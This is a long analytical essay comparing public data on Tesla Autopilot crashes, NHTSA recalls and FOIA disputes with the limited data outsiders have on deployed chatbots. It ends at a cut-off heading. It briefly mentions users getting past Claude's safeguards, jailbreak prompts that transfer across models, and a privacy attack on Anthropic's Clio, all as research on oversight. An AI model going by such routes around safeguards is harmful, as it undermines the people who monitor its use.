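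In June 2019 Riso took the Autopilot computer and the computer behind the central screen from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on could have started a software update and overwritten the snapshot.

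Benavides Leon's family and Angulo spent years trying to get the snapshot, which Tesla said it did not have. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had been taking Autopilot computers apart for years. He says that Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, and that he strongly objected. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data.

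That October, greentheonly searched a copy of the memory and within a few minutes found data that the car had marked for deletion. He also found the message confirming that Tesla had received the snapshot. Marking a file for deletion usually leaves its contents in place until something overwrites them, which is probably why the data was still there after five years.

Electrek gives more credit to Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, and dates important parts of the recovery to early 2025. Moore found the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a short code that identifies a file's exact contents. The plaintiffs could then ask for that specific file instead of whatever Tesla had. They subpoenaed the server logs, and in May 2025, facing a hearing on possible sanctions, Tesla produced the file. The logs showed that Tesla had stored it since 6:16 p.m.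 Pacific time on the day of the crash, two minutes after the collision.

This is hard to reconcile with the testimony of a software engineer on the Autopilot team, who said that someone at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the copy in the company's central database. Perhaps a second copy survived elsewhere on the servers, which might also explain why earlier searches failed.

Both sides said the snapshot supported their case. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The software had then planned a path straight through the parked truck. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs emphasised that the car had not warned him that the road was ending. Moore also found that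 the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot had stayed on.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Smith later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had not hidden it. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers said too much had happened for it to be unintentional. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent but ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

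Smith's explanation is plausible, since the snapshot did support part of Tesla's defence and a company has little reason to hide evidence that helps it. Even if he is right, the police and the victims did not have the best record of the crash for more than five years. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the court that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis. If so, the company could learn from the crash using data that outsiders did not have.

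Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the jury should not have heard the evidence about its handling of the data. Bloom refused, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case is still pending.

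Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A business coalition argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say excessive punitive damages discourage innovation, Electrek reports.

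Few cases produce a public record like this one. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S with Autopilot on died when the car hit a fire truck. The terms are confidential and there will be no trial, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister say Tesla also offered them a lot of money for a confidential settlement, but they wanted the public to know what had happened. Other families may reasonably choose differently. Future plaintiffs may also find the data harder to recover. Tesla has tightened access so much, greentheonly says, that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

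### What Tesla withholds from its crash reports

A lawsuit gives outsiders data on only one crash. To look for patterns across many crashes, they need the reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. NHTSA publishes these reports but, at Tesla's request, withholds three fields: the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the maker designed the system for).

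In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (September 2026), Lambert found that 99.9 percent of Tesla's reports lacked the written account of the crash. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of theirs. But Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the industry's Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, so the public can read an account of at most about one crash in seven.

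Without the written account, a reader often can't tell whether the Tesla hit something or another car hit the Tesla. The operational design domain was a central issue in the Key Largo case, where the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on that road.

Lambert and his colleagues fill some of these gaps by matching the redacted reports to crashes in the local news. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time. The time is in Coordinated Universal Time, so the journalists convert it to local time and compare it with the time police gave. A report from Arizona timed at 03:40, for example, refers to 8:40 the previous evening. The journalists then check the car's model and whether anyone died.

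In a small town with one fatal Tesla crash that month, a match is almost certainly correct, but in Los Angeles it could be a coincidence. The method has connected driver assistance to deaths that news outlets had covered as ordinary accidents. But it can't show what the software did, and it will work much less well for crashes without deaths, because local news outlets often don't cover them.

### Tesla's case for secrecy

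Tesla's main argument for withholding the missing fields is that rivals could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its systems. It made this argument in a lawsuit that the *Washington Post* brought to obtain the fields, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* explains that rivals could judge each software version separately and perhaps work out how many crashes involved each system.

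Tesla argued this more broadly in December 2025, after NHTSA asked it for data on 22 crashes. It said that releasing its answers would reveal what its cars can do and what data they capture and transmit, and that it protects this information carefully even inside the company.

This argument has some merit, because a rival that learned which release had reduced crashes at junctions could concentrate on the same approach without going through the failures that led Tesla to it. But outsiders would need to compare releases in the same way to find out whether Tesla's updates make its cars safer, so any disclosure detailed enough for them would probably be of some use to competitors too. NHTSA could reduce the conflict by publishing the details of each version once Tesla has replaced it, when they would be less useful to a rival.

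The case for privacy applies to information about people, not products. NHTSA withheld the exact locations of crashes from the *Post* because they might identify those involved. This worry seems reasonable, because Lambert can sometimes link a report to a named person using only a city, a time and a few other details. But he relies on information that news outlets have already published, so the additional loss of privacy in those cases is probably small.

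### The Washington Post ruling

On 25 March 2026 a federal judge in Washington decided part of the *Post*'s case. FOIA lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and the judge held that whether information is confidential depends on how the particular company customarily treats it, not on what the rest of the industry does. This greatly weakens the argument that Tesla should disclose its narratives because Ford and Toyota do.

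The *Post* pointed out that Tesla drivers can see some of the same data on their car's touchscreen or in an app. The judge did not think this made the combined data public, according to a summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). NHTSA had also routinely granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, and the judge found that Tesla could reasonably rely on this practice. On that reasoning, an agency that has often agreed to keep a company's data secret can more easily justify doing so again.

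Even when information is confidential, the agency must show that releasing it would foreseeably cause harm. The judge took this to mean genuine harm to the company's business that would discourage others from giving the government similar information. NHTSA showed this for software versions and narratives, but not for the operational design domain, because the facts about possible harm were still in dispute. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) also reports that the agency had not met its burden there.

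The judge also ruled that NHTSA had wrongly withheld other manufacturers' information. The judge thought the privacy interest in crash locations was very slight because the spreadsheet does not identify anyone by itself. However, the judge wanted more information before weighing that privacy interest against the public's interest.

The concern about discouraging companies makes more sense for voluntary reports than for those filed under the Standing General Order. These are compulsory, so Tesla could not respond to publication by refusing to file. It could write vaguer narratives, which would deprive NHTSA of useful detail, but the agency can ask follow-up questions.

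### The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

An earlier FOIA case shows what outsiders can do with the data they obtain. In January 2017 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot that it had opened after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It announced that the crash rate of Teslas had dropped by almost 40 percent after they received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Elon Musk and many news outlets repeated the figure, but NHTSA had not published the crash counts or mileage used to calculate it.

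Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical consultancy in Maryland, describes in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) how it obtained the data and tried to reproduce the result. The firm filed a FOIA request in February 2017 and sued that June after getting no answer. NHTSA then refused the request, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After an unfavourable court opinion, the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. Wolfe's *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits* treats the case as one of several that NHTSA has handled badly.

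NHTSA's calculation was simple. It counted crashes in which an air bag deployed and divided them by the miles driven before and after Autosteer:

before: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

after: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

That is a fall of 39 percent. The error was in the mileage. Tesla had given NHTSA the last odometer reading before Autosteer was installed and the first one after it, not the exact mileage at installation. For many cars, these readings were far apart or missing.

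Suppose a car's readings were 2,000 and 8,000 miles, and it had reached 15,000 by the end of the study. NHTSA would count 2,000 miles before Autosteer and 7,000 after, and ignore the 6,000 in between. If the earlier reading was missing, NHTSA would count no miles before Autosteer, even though the car might have driven almost 8,000. But it would still count any crash during that time.

The firm sorted the cars by how much was known about their mileage:

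| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
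| Total | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

(The negative mileage is another mistake. For a few cars with no final reading, NHTSA subtracted the earlier mileage from zero.)

NHTSA counted 18 crashes but no miles before Autosteer was installed in the cars with only a later reading or neither reading. It appears to have assumed that the cars with neither reading already had Autosteer when Tesla sold them, but it counted crashes in three of those cars as happening before installation.

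For the cars with a gap between their readings, NHTSA left out about 59 million miles of driving, 2.6 times the early mileage it counted for them. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and the omission distorted the early rate more because NHTSA had counted far fewer early miles.

The overall fall depends heavily on how many of those 59 million miles were driven before Autosteer. If half came before and half after, the fall shrinks from 39 percent to about 21 percent. If about 46 million came before, it disappears. Neither calculation includes the miles that the 14,260 cars with only a later reading drove before they received Autosteer.

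No mileage was missing for the 5,714 cars with identical readings, and their crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is not good evidence that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous, because these cars were only 13 percent of the total and the firm said it could not judge how trustworthy the data were. In the firm's statistical model, cars that drove further were also less likely to crash, which is the opposite of what one would expect and may point to further errors.

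NHTSA's data also left out some of the worst crashes from before Autosteer became available, because a car wrecked then could never receive it. This would make the period before Autosteer look safer than it was. Both rates also cover all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on.

NHTSA could have run a better test by comparing these cars with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but it did not ask Tesla about them. An insurance study that the firm cites found 13 percent fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no clear effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. So Autopilot may have prevented some crashes, but NHTSA's figure was not sound evidence that it did. By May 2018 the agency was calling its analysis "cursory", but it did not release the data for another six months.

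## What can outsiders learn about deployed frontier AI?

The public record of driver-assistance crashes is patchy, but it exists. Frontier AI has nothing like it. No public agency publishes a running table of AI failures with the model version and the amount of use behind them, and the reporting laws in the EU and California do not require officials to release what companies tell them. Outsiders have to work from several partial sources:

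| Source | What it counts | Who chooses what comes out | Can outsiders calculate a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Harms that reached the news | Journalists, then the database's contributors | No |
| Developers' misuse reports | Misuse the developer caught | The developer | Not a reliable one |
| Developers' usage studies | Share of conversations of each kind | The developer | Yes, for the questions it asks |
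| Studies by invited researchers | Share of conversations in categories the researchers define | The researchers, after the developer's review | Yes, for common behaviour |
| Donated conversations | Anything in the transcripts | The academics who collect them | Yes, but only for the donors |
| Court-ordered logs | Whatever the lawsuit is about | The parties and the judge | Yes, on that subject |
| Outsiders' own tests | Failures on chosen prompts | The tester | Only per prompt tried |

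### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are the closest thing to a public crash list for AI, and both rely heavily on news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. Often a single prolific contributor supplies most of the articles on an incident. One such contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

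According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), that database listed Tesla most often as the deployer of a system, with 39 incidents to OpenAI's 20. A later study of 1,901 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), covered only companies that file with the US securities regulator, which excluded OpenAI, but it notes that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any of those companies except Alphabet. Neither ranking is evidence about whose product is more dangerous. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million to about 850 million during 2025, so we would expect a longer list of incidents even if each conversation had become safer.

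News coverage also concentrates on deaths and striking human stories, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that technical failures without a victim tend to go unreported. Slow harms probably get even less coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

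In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show that raw incident counts can mislead. They searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

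The number of harmful conversations estimated from the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that did not describe individual cases. One was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

### Numbers that only the developer has

Mengesha and colleagues then tried to estimate a rate, which meant finding out how many such conversations there were in total. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published figures on how often its models responded badly to what it called challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers combined these with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots each month:

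| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, chatbots became much safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses still rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues gave this interpretation a probability of about 59 percent, and assigned most of the remaining probability to the data being too weak to tell.

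The estimated level is probably too high, because OpenAI's figures for bad responses came from challenging conversations and the researchers applied them to all conversations on the subject. The estimated improvement also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's data. The researchers used its results for a few models to represent every chatbot on the market, and used its 0.15 percent figure, published in late 2025, for both years. This is a sensible use of poor data, but there are no alternative figures for anyone who doubts OpenAI's.

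Most of what developers publish is less useful for learning about deployed AI. A system card, the document that accompanies a new model, mainly describes tests done before release. Misuse reports describe real use, but they cover only what the company caught. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats Anthropic's figures for banned accounts as partly a measure of how much the company invests in detection. Bans may therefore rise because detection improved, much as reported crashes may rise because telemetry was repaired.

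### Conversations that users donated

Outsiders can read real transcripts when users agree to share them. For WildChat, the best-known public collection, researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users had to consent twice. *WildChat* (2024) introduced the original release of more than a million conversations, and a later release is several times larger.

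Researchers can use these transcripts to ask questions that no developer has chosen to answer. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 of them to study failures that users did not point out. A database built from news or complaints would miss nearly all of these failures.

Anyone can calculate a rate from WildChat, but it would describe only WildChat's users. Because they didn't need an account, the service may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted explicit or prohibited material. *Trust No Bot* (2024) makes a similar point about sensitive tasks. The original conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The larger release includes later conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) left out everything from September 2024 onwards because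 activity spiked hugely and much of it did not look like people having conversations.

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit has produced a far better sample of ChatGPT conversations, though few people can see it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers joined. In May 2024 they asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

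OpenAI replied that it could not easily search old conversations, because it compresses them for storage and would have to unpack billions of them first. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that leaves out business customers and developers using the API.

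The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant conversations. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that handing over the whole sample would be one of the largest transfers of private personal information a US district court had ever ordered. It was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it argued that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status remains private even after those details are removed. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also noted that the Times had fought to keep its own employees' chat logs confidential.

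As an alternative, OpenAI proposed searching the sample for the publishers' text and handing over the matches. The publishers estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant in this way. For the rest, the parties could use automated labels that described conversations without revealing them.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations in November 2025. She later explained that even conversations with no copied text were relevant to OpenAI's own defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it installed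 a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI's privacy objection was serious, and its proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But under that proposal, the publishers' experts could not have looked for copying that the agreed search missed. With the whole sample, each side can do its own count and dispute the other's method.

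The result is a failure rate based on a large random sample of real use, which is rare in this field. OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If ChatGPT handled a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1,200 cases of copying daily. OpenAI also says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. OpenAI made these arguments in October 2026, before the court had ruled on them.

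Microsoft's figures in the same litigation show how much such a rate depends on the sample and the definition. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, of the 8.2 million Copilot conversations Microsoft produced, 59,545 shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. That is one in 138, about 6,000 times OpenAI's figure. The two rates don't show which product copies more, because Microsoft had chosen conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites, and 16 matching words is a low bar for an assistant that looks up articles to answer questions.

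OpenAI, like Tesla after the Key Largo crash, has been accused of hiding data. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it already had searchable, de-identified logs when it said a sample was necessary, and that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say an employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier claims. These are one side's allegations, and the Tesla case is a reason to take them seriously but not to assume they are true.

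The public gets less from this case than from Benavides in one respect, because a protective order limits the logs to the Times's lawyers and expert analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The logs could probably show how often ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, but nobody in a copyright case has a reason to check.

### Counts without transcripts

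Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing chat logs than to publishing crash reports. Tesla's reports describe a few seconds of driving, while a chat log may describe an illness or an affair in the user's own words. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to publish totals while keeping the conversations private.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a note on some aspect of it, such as the task, leaving out private details. Software groups similar notes and discards any group with too few users or conversations. A model then writes a short description of each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group.

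In a test, Clio correctly categorized 94 percent of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not a major obstacle to publishing more usage data. Tamkin and colleagues say such data could help competitors, which is a more familiar obstacle.

Companies that use such tools still choose the questions. Anthropic used its own tool to study about 400,000 coding sessions, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. That is useful to know, but a safety researcher might have asked how often the agent deleted something it shouldn't have.

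In spring 2026 Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each design a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Stanford team found people delegating consequential work, which affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people break its rules. The researchers could otherwise publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company.

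This design supplies both the numerator and the denominator of a rate, which no incident database can do, but it has limits that matter for safety. Anthropic removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups in each study, mainly where they described how users had got around its safeguards. This removes evidence of how the safeguards fail, though withholding instructions for misuse is reasonable. The pilot also left out business and API customers.

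The researchers could not read any conversations, so they could not easily catch misclassified ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's bad phrasing had made them misleading.

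The rule against small groups also hides rare failures. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations to be included, a failure would have to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear in a study of 250,000. ChatGPT's copying, at one in 830,000, would not appear. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more rare failures.

Opinions differ on how well the current protections work. Anthropic gave the pilot's results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify a user and could not. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Their success rate fell when the system analysed more conversations.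 Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic assumed too weak an attacker in its audit.

They would prefer a formal guarantee. The best-known kind, differential privacy, adds random noise to published results so that no one person's data can change them much. For any result, it requires that

probability with your data ≤ e^ε × probability without your data

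and the same with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can make any published result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. For a simple count in which each person appears once, the usual method would then shift the published number by about 10 on average. A count of 5,000 bad medical answers would survive that easily, but a count of three deaths would be meaningless. Routine failures are therefore good candidates for automatic publication, while rare and severe ones need investigators who can see the records in confidence, as NHTSA does with crashes.

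### Testing the model directly

Outsiders who study AI do have one advantage over those who study cars. Anyone can send a public model thousands of questions and record the answers, which is how Chen, Zaharia and Zou discovered the drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers. Someone who buys a Tesla can try it on a test track, but cannot test its planning software on 10,000 junctions to see what it would do.

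These tests measure only part of what we want to know. For any kind of request:

failures in use = number of requests × share the model gets wrong

Outside testers can measure how often a model gives dangerous answers to a type of question, but only the developer knows how many people ask such questions. Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous answers to 20 percent of questions about combining two particular drugs. If 100,000 people a day ask such questions, 20,000 of them get a dangerous answer, compared with 20 if only 100 people ask.

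Testers also risk losing their accounts, because trying to get dangerous answers from a model can look just like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. In a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. The paper's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time made each company the sole judge.

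In 2025 Longpre and others extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Car owners already have something similar. They can complain to NHTSA about any make, and the agency can look for patterns across manufacturers.

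Anthropic's 2026 contracts instead protect outside researchers by limiting the company's say over what they publish. But Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted. The safe harbour was meant for people no company had invited, who are the most likely to investigate things a developer would prefer they didn't.

Researchers don't need such permission to test an open-weight model. They can download it, examine its internal workings, and keep the same version for as long as they like, so they avoid the problem of a product that changes every few weeks. But nobody knows how people use it. One download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people can copy the file without downloading it again. Some businesses run open-weight models for paying customers and could publish usage counts, but each count would cover only that business's customers, who may be using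 a modified version.

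## Who can force a fix, and does the fix work?

In the United States, NHTSA can order a carmaker to repair a safety defect, but it rarely has to. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a maker that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days, notify the owners and repair the cars for free. Most recalls begin with such a decision, sometimes after pressure from NHTSA's investigators and sometimes because the maker found the defect itself.

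If the maker refuses, the process is much slower. A panel decides whether NHTSA needs to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. The agency then has to publish an initial decision, hear the maker's objections and issue a final order. The maker can fight the order in court, where the government has to prove that the defect exists. In the 1980s the government tried to make General Motors recall 1.1 million cars over rear brakes that allegedly locked too early, but a federal appeals court ruled for GM in 1988.

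Both sides therefore have good reason to settle. NHTSA began discussing its concerns about Autopilot with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to its May 2024 letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009*. Tesla filed a recall 57 days after that first meeting, while still disputing the agency's analysis. A settlement like this gets a repair to drivers years sooner than a lawsuit would, but the maker designs the repair and NHTSA does not approve it in advance. NHTSA can check the repair afterwards by opening a recall query, and it can order the maker to do more if the repair falls short.

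NHTSA also lets makers fix some faults without a recall, as it did with Tesla's Smart Summon. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes involving the feature but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Autopilot was a more serious case. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla's recall, numbered 23V838, covered 2,031,220 cars. The repair was an over-the-air update with five parts:

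| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that the automatic steering had switched off | An optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs |
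| Drivers stopped paying attention soon after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments of use |
| Drivers kept ignoring warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera |
| Drivers missed the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

Some of this was clearly aimed at real failures. Under the new rule, George McGee, who had 23 lockouts, would probably have been suspended for much of the three months before the Key Largo crash.

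Tesla distributed the update very quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had repaired 1,821,966 cars, or 90 percent, by its first report in May 2024, and 2,007,492, or about 99 percent, by January 2026. Recalls that need a workshop visit go much more slowly. For example, Tesla recalled 487 cars whose air bags might tear as they inflated. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) shows that Tesla had repaired 25 percent of them by the first report and 75 percent by the sixth.

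A software update can be finished before the recall paperwork. By mid-September 2024, Tesla had installed the new software on all 25 cars in another recall. Tesla (2025) told NHTSA the following February that it would not write to the owners, because the law does not require a letter once the car is repaired.

### Installed, but did it work?

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, with no recorded injuries, in the three categories the investigation had identified. According to a later letter to Tesla, all 20 cars had the update. In nine crashes the front of the car hit something in its path, in six the car lost traction, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

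We can't tell from these crashes whether the update worked well, slightly or not at all. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same categories in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The 20 in the four and a half months after the recall come to fewer than five a month, so the update may have prevented most such crashes. But the later count was preliminary and left out cars that did not yet have the update, and Tesla often reported crashes months late.

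NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot, listed separately for cars with and without the update. The agency could then judge whether the update worked by comparing the two groups' crash rates over the same weeks, when the weather and traffic were similar. The comparison would be imperfect, since owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers, but it would be far better than a bare count of crashes. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had ever predicted what share of crashes each part of the update would prevent.

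The agency's other reasons for doubt concern the design of the repair and seem stronger. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The test was preliminary, but a car with a covered camera has to judge attention mainly from the driver's hands on the wheel, the check that inattentive drivers had already been passing.

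The one-pull setting was also off by default on cars that received the update after sale. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. It was the part of the repair meant to address accidental steering overrides, but Tesla's 99 percent repair figure still includes cars whose owners never turned it on. NHTSA asked how many cars had the setting active each week.

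Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of driver monitoring after activation. The change may have been an improvement, but it illustrates a weakness of software repairs. A maker can weaken an attention check with its next update, while a new air bag stays in the car, so a regulator may have to test a software repair more than once.

Finally, NHTSA asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes in which the car slid on a wet road. These crashes had outnumbered accidental overrides in the investigation. Without a recall, the maker doesn't have to notify owners or report how many cars have the repair. Tesla could reasonably reply that drivers benefit from an update whatever its legal status, and that companies might make fewer improvements if each one required a recall. According to NHTSA, a petitioner similarly alleges that Ford responded to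 engine failures with a software patch instead of a recall.

The share of crashes that a repair prevents depends on both its reach and its quality:

share of crashes prevented = share of cars repaired × share of crashes the repair prevents in those cars

An update that reaches 99 percent of cars but prevents only 20 percent of the relevant crashes in them would prevent about 20 percent overall. A workshop repair that reaches 75 percent of cars and prevents 90 percent of those crashes in them would prevent about 68 percent. Quarterly recall reports give only the share of cars fixed, which is much easier to measure than the share of crashes prevented.

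The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. The public knows almost exactly how many cars have the repair, but NHTSA does not seem to have published a finding on whether it works. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version. In August 2024, Tesla got more time to answer a question about how it uses research on human behaviour in designing Autopilot (NHTSA, 2024).

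### When every car has the update

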